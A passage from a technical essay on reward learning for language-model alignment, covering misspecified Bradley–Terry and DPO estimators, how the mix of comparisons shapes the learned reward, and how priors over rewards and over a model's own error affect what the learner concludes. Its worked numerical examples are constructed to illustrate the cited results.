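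In simulations for *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), a model with the wrong noise distribution gave one item a score that was off by more than 0.16 on average, but its estimates of the feature weights showed no bias. The theory guarantees only that the weights keep their proportions, so other sets of questions could give less favourable results.

Recent work treats the *link function*, which turns reward gaps into choice probabilities, as unknown. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates an increasing link from the data along with the scores. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) shows that a learner can find the best chatbot policy within a fixed limit on how far it may move from the original, even when the link is unknown. Reward gaps must add up, so the gap between the first and third response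 equals the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. With at least three responses and a rich enough set of comparisons, this constraint determines the rewards for each prompt up to a constant and a common scale. Comparisons of a single pair are not enough, because any increasing link might fit them. This approach still assumes that choices depend only on the gap in one shared reward, so it does not handle annotators with different tastes.

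### A reward class that is too small

So far, the learner could mostly give each response whatever score fitted best, but a neural network cannot, because it uses the same weights to score every response. The consequences are easiest to see in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a widely used method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is to find the chatbot policy π with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from the original policy π₀. A policy here is a probability for each response y. If every policy is available, the best one is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). Solving this for the reward gives

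r(y) = λ · log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + constant

The constant cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Every setting of the weights therefore corresponds to an implicit reward.

A chatbot has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards are a small subset of all rewards. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with unlimited data, DPO picks from this subset the reward that minimises

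Σ n(A, B) · KL(real choices between A and B, predicted choices)

where n(A, B) is the number of times people compare A and B. They call this a weighted KL projection of the true reward. It is the pseudo-true reward again, with the chatbot's implicit rewards as the learner's class. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) establish the same weighting for Bradley–Terry learning in general in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

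Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses in which DPO can reverse the order of the best two. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, which are equivalent to (1, 2, 0) because only differences count, and people's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The chatbot has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, where all three are equally likely, so the implicit rewards are (a, −a, 0) with a = λθ. Response 2 correctly ranks above response 1 if a is negative, and the order is reversed if a is positive. They find that DPO reverses the order when comparisons of responses 1 and 3 vastly outnumber the others.

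A constructed calculation shows where the reversal begins. Suppose people compare only responses 1 and 2 and responses 1 and 3, and let q be the share of questions about 1 and 3. The real log-odds of choosing response 1 are −1 against response 2 and +1 against response 3. The learner predicts 2a and a. The slope of the average log-likelihood is therefore

(1 − q) · 2 · [σ(−1) − σ(2a)] + q · [σ(1) − σ(a)]

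At a = 0 both predictions are one half, so the brackets equal −0.231 and +0.231, and the slope is 0.231 · (3q − 2). The log-likelihood has a single peak, which lies to the right of zero when this slope is positive. The learned order of responses 1 and 2 is therefore wrong when q is greater than two-thirds.

| Share of questions about responses 1 and 3 | Learned a | Learned reward of response 1 minus response 2 (truth: −1) |
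|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 50% | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The learner gets the comparison of responses 1 and 3 roughly right by raising a, which pushes response 2 down even though nobody has said anything against it. At 90%, the learned difference between responses 1 and 2 is about as large as the true one but has the wrong sign. With λ = 1, training on this mix lowers the chatbot's average true reward from 1 to 0.88. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited clean data.

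A separate reward model with a free score for each response would recover (1, 2, 0) exactly. Ordinary RLHF would then move θ in the right direction even with this limited chatbot. The example is extreme, since real chatbots have billions of weights, and it proves only that reversals can happen.

Separate reward models can also be limited in which reward functions they can represent. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about rewards that are linear in fixed features, as when only the last layer of a reward model is trained. For some sets of responses and annotators, such a model ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. This can happen when the unanimous comparison depends on a combination of features that matters little to the rest of the data, so getting that comparison wrong lets the model fit the others better. Later work extends the result to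 richer classes of reward functions. If each response has its own free score, this reversal cannot happen under the Borda theorem's conditions, because a response that every annotator prefers to another always has the higher Borda count.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills and Li (2026) separate this kind of error from a failure of the Bradley–Terry model itself. Their measure, the triangle-curl, adds the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The sum is zero for every three options exactly when some reward reproduces all the choices. In the DPO example the sum is zero, and all the error comes from the chatbot's limited class. With 20% random choices and true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the sum is 1.42 + 1.42 − 2.05 ≈ 0.78, and a larger network would not remove the error.

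### How the questions change the limit

When the learner cannot reproduce people's choices, the reward it converges to depends partly on the query distribution, however many people answer. In the colour example, the learner gives blue a reward 0.41 higher than red if people compare only those two. Adding green to the comparisons puts red on top, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. If both colours in each question are drawn independently from the same distribution, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than 20% of the draws.

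In language-model training, that share can depend on which responses happen to be sampled. Developers usually draw the responses from a model, which often phrases the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-duplicates can change the learned rewards of other responses. A poor answer that appears in many versions would correspond to green.

The learned reward is also hard to predict from simple statistics of the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses, two with some trait and two without. People's average log-odds favour the responses with the trait, but the Bradley–Terry learner gives those responses the lower average reward. This can happen only because no reward reproduces all the choices.

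Developers sometimes build comparisons by drawing the winner from a "good" source and the loser, independently, from a "bad" one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry then holds exactly, and that a response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the good source divided by its probability under the bad one. Suppose 80% of responses from the good source are long, compared with 20% from the bad source, and the sources are otherwise identical. The learned reward is then 2.8 higher for long responses than for short ones. This reward fits the comparisons perfectly, but it reflects how the two sources differ rather than what anyone values.

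Econometricians face the same dependence, but they usually don't choose the sampling scheme. A study of how commuters choose between bus and car typically records trips that people made. Even if the model is wrong, its pseudo-true value summarises how a real population behaves in the situations it faces. Hjort distinguishes such random samples from experiments in which the researcher sets the conditions. Reward learning is closer to an experiment, because the developer chooses the prompts, the models that write the responses and the pairs that people see, and some learners choose their own next question. The resulting mix of comparisons need not match any population of interest, including the responses that the chatbot will give after training.

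Hjort suggests making use of the dependence by giving more weight to the observations that matter most for the intended use. A developer could likewise give more weight to comparisons that resemble the responses the chatbot will eventually give. Fitting the same votes under several weightings would also show how strongly the learned reward depends on the questions. But a reward that stays the same across weightings could still be wrong. In the earlier length example, the wrong reward fits perfectly, so it remains the pseudo-true reward under any weighting that still identifies the rewards.

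## What the prior over rewards still decides after unlimited data

Changing a learner's prior over rewards while keeping its choice model usually makes little difference after a few hundred comparisons. But the prior still matters if it rules out the reward that fits best, or if people's choices carry no information about some part of the reward. When two candidate rewards fit equally well, the posterior may never converge.

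### How the prior fades

Suppose people choose response A over response B 70% of the time, so the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The learner's prior for the reward gap between them is a standard normal distribution, a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After n comparisons, the most probable gap θ solves

n · [0.7 − σ(θ)] = θ

The left side is the pull of the votes towards 0.85, and the right side is the pull of the prior towards 0. Only the pull of the votes grows with n.

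| Comparisons | Most probable gap | Shift due to the prior | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.843 | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.847 | 0.0004 | 0.022 |

In the lower rows, ten times as many comparisons divide the shift by ten but the width of the posterior by only about three, so the prior's effect becomes negligible even relative to the remaining uncertainty. The effect of a badly wrong prior starts larger but shrinks at the same rate. If the bell-curve prior is centered at −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the right answer is almost six standard deviations from that center, yet the shift is only 0.05 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.005 after 10,000.

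This fading depends on conditions that Bochkina lists for wrong models. One reward must fit better than all others, the prior must give some probability to every neighbourhood of that reward, and the KL divergence must rise in every direction away from it. Each exception below breaks one of these conditions.

### Rewards with zero prior probability

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a reward with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. This is why Kleijn and van der Vaart, like Berk, define the limit of the posterior relative to the prior's *support*, roughly the set of rewards it allows. Narrowing the support can change the pseudo-true reward, just as choosing a smaller network can.

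A prior that rules out the true value of one part of the reward can also distort what the learner infers about the parts it leaves open. Suppose people value accuracy at 1 per unit and length at −0.5 per unit, and their choices follow Bradley–Terry, but the learner's prior rules out any dislike of length. In every question, one response is more accurate by one unit. It is equally long in half the questions and one unit longer in the other half. The true log-odds of choosing the more accurate response are 1 and 0.5, respectively. The learner's best fit sets the weight of length to zero, so it predicts the same log-odds in both cases. Its accuracy weight converges to 0.74 instead of 1 because it wrongly attributes the effect of length to accuracy.

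Data can overcome a tiny prior probability, but not one of zero. The true weights gain an average of 0.0068 in log-odds per comparison over this compromise. If the learner had started with odds of a million to one against them, about 2,000 comparisons would have brought the odds to even.

### Ties and the random walk of beliefs

Now suppose that people choose A and B equally often, and that the learner considers only two rewards. One predicts that people choose A 70% of the time and the other predicts 30%, so they are equally wrong. Each choice of A adds 0.85 to the log posterior odds and each choice of B subtracts 0.85. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk, whose typical distance from zero after n comparisons is 0.85 · √n. After 10,000 comparisons that distance is about 85, or odds of roughly 10³⁷ to 1. Only 4% of such datasets leave the posterior probability of each reward between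 1% and 99%. In the rest, the learner is nearly certain of one reward, although both predict people's choices equally well on average.

The prior odds hardly matter here, since three opposing votes outweigh a prior that favours one reward by ten to one. More data doesn't make the learner settle on one reward, because a random walk of this kind keeps returning to zero however far it has strayed. The learner therefore swings between near-certainty in one reward and near-certainty in the other, with ever longer spells between swings. Berk's finding that the posterior need not converge covers behaviour like this.

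In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied such ties because Bayesian methods in biology often give near-total support to conflicting evolutionary trees. In their simplest case, a coin is fair, but the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. The share of datasets with a posterior between 1% and 99% falls from 27% after 1,000 tosses to 0.9% after a million.

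Near ties are also a problem because the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", as Yang and Zhu put it. When they replaced the 40% hypothesis with 42%, which is slightly less wrong, the posterior still put more than 99% probability on the worse hypothesis in 15% of datasets with 1,000 tosses. That share stays above 1% until about 11,600 tosses.

In reward learning, near ties seem most likely when the candidate rewards are opposites, such as one that favours long answers and one that favours short ones, and some annotators prefer each. The remedy in the 70/30 example is to allow a reward that scores A and B equally. Each comparison raises that reward's log-odds against either rival by 0.087, so 100 comparisons multiply its odds by about 6,000.

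If the prior allows every gap, the estimated gap converges to zero, but this does not settle which response is better. Yang and Zhu show that when measurements vary around a true value of zero, the posterior probability that the value is positive does not approach one half. It is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 if the model assumes the right variance, and it tends to land near 0 or 1 if the assumed variance is too small.

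Correlated votes have the same effect as too small a variance. In the earlier example of 200 annotators, the posterior variance was 10.8 times too small. If the population they came from were evenly split, about 48% of datasets would make the learner more than 99% sure which response is better, compared with 2% if the votes were independent.

### Rewards that choices cannot distinguish

Divide the reward into two parts, u and v, such that the choice probabilities depend only on u. The likelihood is then the same for every v, and Bayes' rule gives

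P(u, v | choices) = P(u | choices) · P(v | u)

The last factor comes from the prior and does not depend on the data, so the learner's beliefs about v given u stay the same however many choices it observes.

When the data are comparisons, v includes the overall reward level of each prompt. People normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x changes no choice probability. If the learner doesn't know the noise level β, the data also leave the scale of the reward undetermined, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves every prediction the same.

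Suppose, in the earlier case where people never compare coding answers with poems, that A and B are coding answers and C and D are poems. The prior treats their four rewards as independent standard normal variables. The learner finds from unlimited votes that A is better than B by 1 and C is better than D by 2. Its best estimate of A − C is then −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. This estimate depends on the prior's assumption that coding answers and poems are equally good on average. A prior that put coding answers 1 higher on average would give +0.5, and more votes comparing coding answers with each other or poems with each other could not show which estimate is better.

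Ordinary RLHF can find the best policy without these levels, because it chooses among responses to one prompt at a time and the constant cancels. The levels matter if a system uses the reward to decide which of two tasks to do first, or if developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They therefore add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which works like a prior that centres every pair on zero. The penalty makes the models comparable but provides no evidence about which prompts have better answers.

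Some parts of the reward fall between these extremes because only a few choices are informative about them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers noiseless choices and a reward that weighs two qualities, such as truthfulness and following instructions. A pair of responses is informative about the trade-off only if each response is better on one quality. With normally distributed qualities, this is true of half the pairs if the qualities are uncorrelated, but only 14% if their correlation is 0.9. At 0.99 it would be 4.5%, or about 450 pairs in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. The influence of the prior on the trade-off fades only as these informative pairs accumulate.

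Pukdee and colleagues measure such gaps in coverage with a quantity called connectivity. For two candidate rewards f and g, they calculate how much f and g disagree about the difference in reward within each compared pair, average the square of that disagreement over the pairs, and divide by the variance of f − g over the responses used to test the reward. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio for any f and g in the learner's class. It is zero if two rewards predict the same choices on every question but rank test responses differently. Their bound on the learner's error grows in proportion to 1/connectivity.

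To test on real data whether connectivity predicts accuracy, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of these, UltraFeedback. Training on SHP, which had a connectivity of 0.0015, gave 78% accuracy. Two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had connectivities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 and gave 74% and 75%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82%, despite a connectivity of only 0.0009. The researchers attribute this to larger reward gaps. The results are modest evidence that connectivity predicts accuracy, because they cover only four datasets and the test labels came from another reward model.

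Demonstrations have their own equivalences, because an action also affects what happens later. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the person discounts each further step. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ to every state and changes the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every path from that state. Suppose a commuter can walk to work through a park or along a street, with γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 5 for the park and 0 elsewhere. Entering the park adds 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. We therefore cannot tell from the commuter's walks whether they enjoy arriving in the park and hate leaving it, or care about neither.

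The other equivalence, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both states produces the same behaviour as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) define both transformations in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They note that these are the only transformations that leave Boltzmann-rational behaviour unchanged when the learner knows β and the person weighs long-run consequences. The result comes from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

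If the choice model is right and the environment stays the same, this ambiguity is harmless, because neither transformation changes the ranking of policies. It can matter in a new environment. For example, if the state with a reward of 2 becomes 90% likely, the action is worth 1.8 under one reward and still 1 under the other, and the relative weight of these two values depends only on the prior.

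A developer can sometimes remove the ambiguity by restricting the prior's support. For example, Skalse and Abate's definitions allow the learner to consider only rewards that depend on the current state alone. This would rule out the shaped reward in the commuter example, where the extra 4.5 depends on the next state. Comparisons of short video clips, like those in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, can also help. Shaping changes a clip's total reward according to where the clip starts and ends, so comparing clips with different endings can reveal Φ if people judge only what happens in the clip.

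### What acts as a prior in a neural reward model

A reward model trained by maximum likelihood has no explicit prior, but its initial weights can take the place of P(v | u). If the model's last layer scores a response by w·x, where x is a list of the response's features, each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights w along the feature differences between compared responses. In any direction perpendicular to all of these differences, w keeps its initial value. A penalty on squared weights, which corresponds to a normal prior around zero, would instead pull w towards zero in those directions. Pretraining, the earlier training of the underlying language model on large amounts of text, shapes the features x and so affects how the reward model scores responses unlike any that people compared.

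Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured disagreement between reward models that differ only in the last layer. They partly trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on about 50,000 preference pairs, then froze everything below the last layer and trained ten parallel last layers on the same pairs. On benchmark responses, the variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 (a standard deviation of about 2). The reward difference between the better and the worse response also varied substantially across the layers, so they differed by more than a constant.

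Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and randomness in training. But the ten layers shared the same training batches, so they differed mainly in their starting weights. If the data constrain every direction in weight space, the log-likelihood of a last layer on fixed features has a single peak, so longer training would probably have brought the layers closer together. The result is therefore better evidence that the prior's influence had not yet faded than that it would persist indefinitely.

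An older experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues also varied pretraining. They pretrained five copies of T5, another Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy with five further seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for summaries and 69.2% for helpful dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

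Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each ranked the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time on both tasks and at every size. Some of those differences may have been between responses of nearly equal quality. But a model's top choices also received significantly lower scores from models with a different pretraining seed than from models with the same seed. Disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser to maximise one model's reward, especially under a weak KL penalty.

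Models with different seeds can share errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that people's choices determined the reward. Even groups of five models with different pretraining seeds gave high scores to some bad responses, and assistants trained on their combined helpfulness scores overused formulaic answer formats.

Differences between model families can be more systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models, one on Meta's Llama and one on Google's Gemma, with the same 77,000 preference pairs and the same settings. They used each model to score the words in its vocabulary as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based model did, and words about relationships,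 such as "love", lower. The probabilities that the language models gave these words before any preference training show the same pattern.

The gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through, when they had seen roughly two-thirds of the pairs once. With a second dataset, reducing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. The differences may have persisted because preference datasets contain few comparisons that bear on one-word answers about values, or because training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

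Regularisation may make the influence of pretraining last longer. Christian and colleagues also examined published Llama and Gemma reward models trained with a penalty meant to preserve the language model's ability to generate text. The models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, although the comparison did not isolate the effect of the penalty.

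## What happens when the learner has a prior over its own model's error

If a learner treats its choice model as exact, its prior over rewards usually stops mattering after enough comparisons. If it allows for error in the model, it also needs a prior over that error, which continues to matter however many comparisons of the same kind it sees. Andrews and colleagues found that, with unlimited data, such a learner should settle on the pseudo-true value if it expects the error to be tiny and its error prior has thin tails, but very small changes to that prior undo the result.

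### Three log-odds and two unknown rewards

To leave out sampling noise, Andrews and colleagues assume that the learner knows the distribution of the data exactly. Its model implies that Y − Xθ = 0, where Y lists k quantities computed from the data, θ lists the p quantities the learner wants to know, and X is a known matrix that links them. In reality

Y − Xθ = η

where η is the model's error. They mostly study cases with k greater than p, so the model has more equations than unknowns and can visibly fail to fit.

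The application to rewards here is constructed. Y holds the log-odds for each pair of responses, θ holds the rewards, and each row of X has a 1 for the first response in the pair and a −1 for the second. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time. This gives three equations:

1.0 = r(A) − r(B) + η(AB)

1.0 = r(B) − r(C) + η(BC)

1.4 = r(A) − r(C) + η(AC)

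With C's reward fixed at 0, there are two unknown rewards and three unknown errors. No reward fits without errors, because the first two gaps add up to 2.0 instead of 1.4.

For any candidate reward θ, let Q(θ) be the weighted sum of the squared errors it requires. The pseudo-true reward minimises Q, and the minimum is the *misfit J*. With equal weights, the pseudo-true reward is (1.6, 0.8, 0). It misses each of the three log-odds by 0.2, so J = 3 × 0.2² = 0.12.

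A Bradley–Terry learner minimises KL divergence instead, which gives almost the same answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that when all choices are close to 50–50, the KL target is a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. Away from 50–50, multiplying each weight by p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability, gives a better approximation, because lopsided comparisons constrain the log-odds less. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the exact KL target is (1.65, 0.82, 0), and the fit with the p(1 − p) factor gives (1.63, 0.81, 0).

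Xing also shows that when choices are near 50–50, the best reward's KL divergence per comparison is about one-eighth of the average squared miss. In the example, this rule gives 0.04/8 = 0.005, and the exact figure is 0.0036. Because the divergence is so small, the misfit is easy to overlook in a reward model's average accuracy.

### An error prior that treats all directions alike

When the learner knows Y exactly, Bayes' rule becomes

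P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) · P(η = Y − Xθ)

The prior over the model's error takes the place of the likelihood. A reward's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the prior probability of the model error that the reward would require.

The learner needs some prior over its model's error, because any reward fits the data if the errors are unrestricted. Xing proves that any reward still fits in a model where limited attention shrinks reward gaps by a different factor for each comparison and fixed tendencies, such as a liking for familiar formats, shift the log-odds.

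Andrews and colleagues ask which error priors would justify relying on Q at all. They look for priors under which the posterior depends on the data only through Q and its weights W. They also require the error prior to be smooth, to have mean zero, and not to depend on X, which in this example records the pairs people compared. Their Proposition 1 shows that the posterior then has the required form exactly when the error prior is *rotation-invariant*, meaning that its density depends only on the weighted sum of squares η′Wη:

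P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) · f(Q(θ))

The function f describes how fast the learner's belief falls as the error grows. The proof compares the logarithm of the error prior with the logarithm of the posterior. Because the prior must work for every X, it can differ from a function of η′Wη only by a factor whose logarithm is linear in η. Such a factor would tilt the prior in one direction, but the prior must have mean zero, so it cannot contain one.

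With equal weights, rotation invariance means that the learner considers all errors of the same total size equally likely. The errors (0.2, 0.2, −0.2) have a squared size of 0.12, and so does an error of 0.245 in A's favour in both of A's comparisons. The second pattern would be expected if A were long and people liked length, and it adds nothing to J because it is indistinguishable from a higher reward for A. In human feedback, biases that affect a response in the same way across comparisons are probably more common than cyclic errors, so rotation invariance is a strong assumption here.

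The weights also express a belief about how large the model's error is on each pair. If a developer expects errors on the A–C pair to be twice as large as on the others, that pair should get a quarter of the weight each of the others gets, and the fitted gap between A and B rises from 0.8 to 0.9. In ordinary reward-model training, the weights come mainly from how often people compared each pair. Under this framework, the developer implicitly assumes that Bradley–Terry errs least on the pairs people compared most often, and there is no obvious reason to believe that.

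### When the posterior concentrates anyway

Andrews and colleagues replace f(Q) with f(Q/c), where a smaller scale c means the learner expects smaller errors. For a normal error prior with equal weights, c is the variance of each error. As c approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value (their Proposition 2), provided that the prior over θ is continuous and positive there and the error prior has thin tails. The tails are thin if, for every a greater than 1, the ratio f(au)/f(u) approaches zero as u grows. The normal distribution satisfies this condition.

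The argument is short. Any reward other than the pseudo-true one has Q = J + d for some positive d. Its density relative to the pseudo-true reward, apart from the prior over rewards, is

f((J + d)/c) / f(J/c)

As c shrinks, both arguments grow, but the one in the numerator stays larger by the constant factor (J + d)/J. The ratio therefore goes to zero if the error prior has thin tails. In the example, a gap of 1.08 between A and B would require a total squared error of at least 0.24, twice the minimum. With a normal error prior, the ratio is 0.0025 at c = 0.01 and about 10⁻²⁶ at c = 0.001.

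This argument does not require J to be small. At c = 0.001, the learner expected a total squared error of 0.003 but finds that it is at least 0.12, forty times as much. It still concludes that the error is no larger than that minimum, and so becomes nearly certain of the pseudo-true reward.

Proposition 3 extends the result to decisions. Suppose the set of actions is compact (roughly, bounded and including its limits), the loss is bounded and varies smoothly enough, and each value of θ has one best action. Then, as c approaches zero, the learner's best action approaches the one it would take if the pseudo-true value were true. A researcher reporting to readers with such priors could publish only the pseudo-true value, and each reader could use it to work out the best action for their own purposes.

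### The ordinary learner as the dogmatic case

An ordinary Bayesian reward learner gives probability one to η = 0. If it were given the exact values of the three log-odds, it could not apply Bayes' rule, because its model rules them out under every reward. It avoids this only because it always has a finite number of votes, and it attributes every departure from Bradley–Terry to chance.

In the example, if people cast m votes on each pair, the observed log-odds for each pair has a sampling variance of about 5.5/m. The ordinary learner's posterior is therefore close to that of a learner who knows the log-odds exactly and has a normal error prior with c = 5.5/m. Collecting more votes has the same effect as shrinking c in Proposition 2.

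After 5,500 votes per pair, c is 0.001 and the standard deviation of the gap between A and B is only 0.026. But if Bradley–Terry were true, the probability of a misfit this large would be less than one in 10²⁶. A simple test would reject the model. Bayes' rule only compares the rewards inside the model with each other, so the learner becomes certain of the one that fits least badly, even though they all fit badly.

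### A doubt of one in a thousand

In Proposition 4, the learner's prior over its model's error is a mixture. The thin-tailed prior with scale c has weight 1 − φ, and another fixed prior, which gives every possible error a positive density, has a small weight φ. If J is greater than zero, then as c approaches zero the posterior approaches the one that the second prior would produce alone, however small φ is.

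In the three-response example, let the prior over rewards be flat, and let both error priors be normal around zero. The narrow one has variance c, the wide one has variance 1, and φ is 0.001. After seeing the data, the odds of the narrow prior against the wide one are

999 · (1/√c) · exp(0.06 − 0.06/c)

where 0.06 is half of J. The factor 1/√c rewards the narrow prior for its precision, while the exponential penalises it for the misfit and wins as c shrinks.

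| Variance c of the narrow prior | Posterior weight of the wide prior | Standard deviation of the A–B gap, narrow prior alone | Standard deviation of the A–B gap, with the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | practically 1 | 0.03 | 0.82 |

As the main prior becomes more confident, the learner's uncertainty first falls and then jumps to 0.82, its value under the wide prior. The wide prior's weight rises from about 4% after 550 votes per pair to 92% after 1,100.

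Andrews and colleagues compare this to a specification test, in which a researcher checks the model against the data before using it. A positive J amounts to rejecting the narrow prior, and the learner then relies on the wide one. If people had chosen A over C with log-odds of 2.0, J would have been zero and the wide prior would have had a weight of only 0.00003 at c = 0.001. The learner would then have been nearly certain of the fitted reward, even if that reward fitted well only because people like long answers.

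The wider posterior can change what the learner should do. Suppose that replacing B with A gains 1 if A is better and loses 10 if it is worse. Under the narrow prior with c = 0.01, A is almost certainly better and the learner should switch. Under the wide prior, the probability that A is better is 84%, so switching has an expected value of 0.84 − 1.64 = −0.8 and the learner should keep B.

The ranking can reverse if the learner suspects that people err in a particular direction. Suppose the wide prior has the same variance but is centred on people overrating A by 1 in both of its comparisons. This shift leaves J unchanged, so the posterior weights are the same as in the table. The expected gap between A and B is 0.76 at c = 0.01, −0.12 at c = 0.005 and −0.2 in the limit. The negative values mean that B ranks ahead of A, even though the suspicion had a prior probability of only one in a thousand.

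Proposition 4 holds φ fixed while c goes to zero. If φ shrank fast enough, the posterior would still concentrate. But at c = 0.001, the narrow prior dominates only if φ is below about 3 × 10⁻²⁵, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence in a model of human choice. Holding φ fixed is easier to object to when c is not tiny compared with J. At c = 0.1, the doubt hardly matters, because the main prior already allows for errors of the size seen in the data.

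The result also requires J to be positive in real data. Xing tested this on public votes from Chatbot Arena, keeping 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. About 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds came from cycles that no set of scores can reproduce. Simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gave 2.5% on average, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached the observed figure. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Pooling different voters and prompts could also cause such cycles, even if no voter's attention lapsed.

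The misfit was also small, roughly 0.0013 bits per vote after correcting for sampling noise. By the one-eighth rule, this corresponds to a typical miss of a little under 0.1 in log-odds, enough to turn an even contest into about 52 to 48. So J is probably above zero even for a simple leaderboard, and a learner with a little doubt about its model would abandon the narrow prior after enough votes. Its uncertainty about the scores should then depend on its beliefs about errors that leave no misfit.

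### Heavy tails

A learner can also fail to concentrate without a second prior if its error prior is a multivariate t distribution, which resembles the normal near its centre but has heavier tails. This distribution arises when errors are normal but their variance is unknown, so it suits a learner that is unsure how wrong its model is. With 3 degrees of freedom and three log-odds, f(u) is proportional to (1 + u/3)⁻³.

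As the scale c approaches zero, the density of a reward relative to the pseudo-true one approaches (1 + d/J)⁻³. A reward that needs twice the minimum squared error therefore has one-eighth the density of the pseudo-true reward, however small an error the learner first expected.

With a flat prior over rewards, the limiting posterior is a t distribution. It has the error prior's degrees of freedom plus k − p, which here is 3 + 1 = 4. The gap between A and B has a scale of √(0.12 × ⅔ / 4) = 0.14, where ⅔ comes from the layout of the comparisons. Multiplying this scale by 2.78, the critical value for 4 degrees of freedom, gives a 95% interval of 0.8 ± 0.39.

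| Scale c | 95% interval for the A–B gap, normal error prior | 95% interval for the A–B gap, t error prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 ± 1.60 | 0.8 ± 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.51 | 0.8 ± 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 ± 0.16 | 0.8 ± 0.44 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 ± 0.05 | 0.8 ± 0.40 |
| approaching 0 | 0.8 ± 0 | 0.8 ± 0.39 |

The two priors lead to different conclusions once the learner knows that its model is wrong. Suppose it learns only that the size of the error (the square root of η′Wη) is at least √0.12 ≈ 0.35. The probability that the error is more than twice that size is about three in 100 million under the normal prior with c = 0.01, but approaches one in eight under the t prior as c shrinks. A learner whose prior has thin tails therefore concludes that the error is little larger than the misfit it can see, while one whose prior has heavy tails still considers a much larger error possible. A similar condition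 on the tails determines whether two learners with slightly different priors end up agreeing.

Andrews and colleagues also consider a power-law error prior, f(u) = u^(−α). Changing c then multiplies f by a constant, which cancels in Bayes' rule, so the posterior is the same for every c. With α = 4, the interval in the example is always 0.8 ± 0.28.

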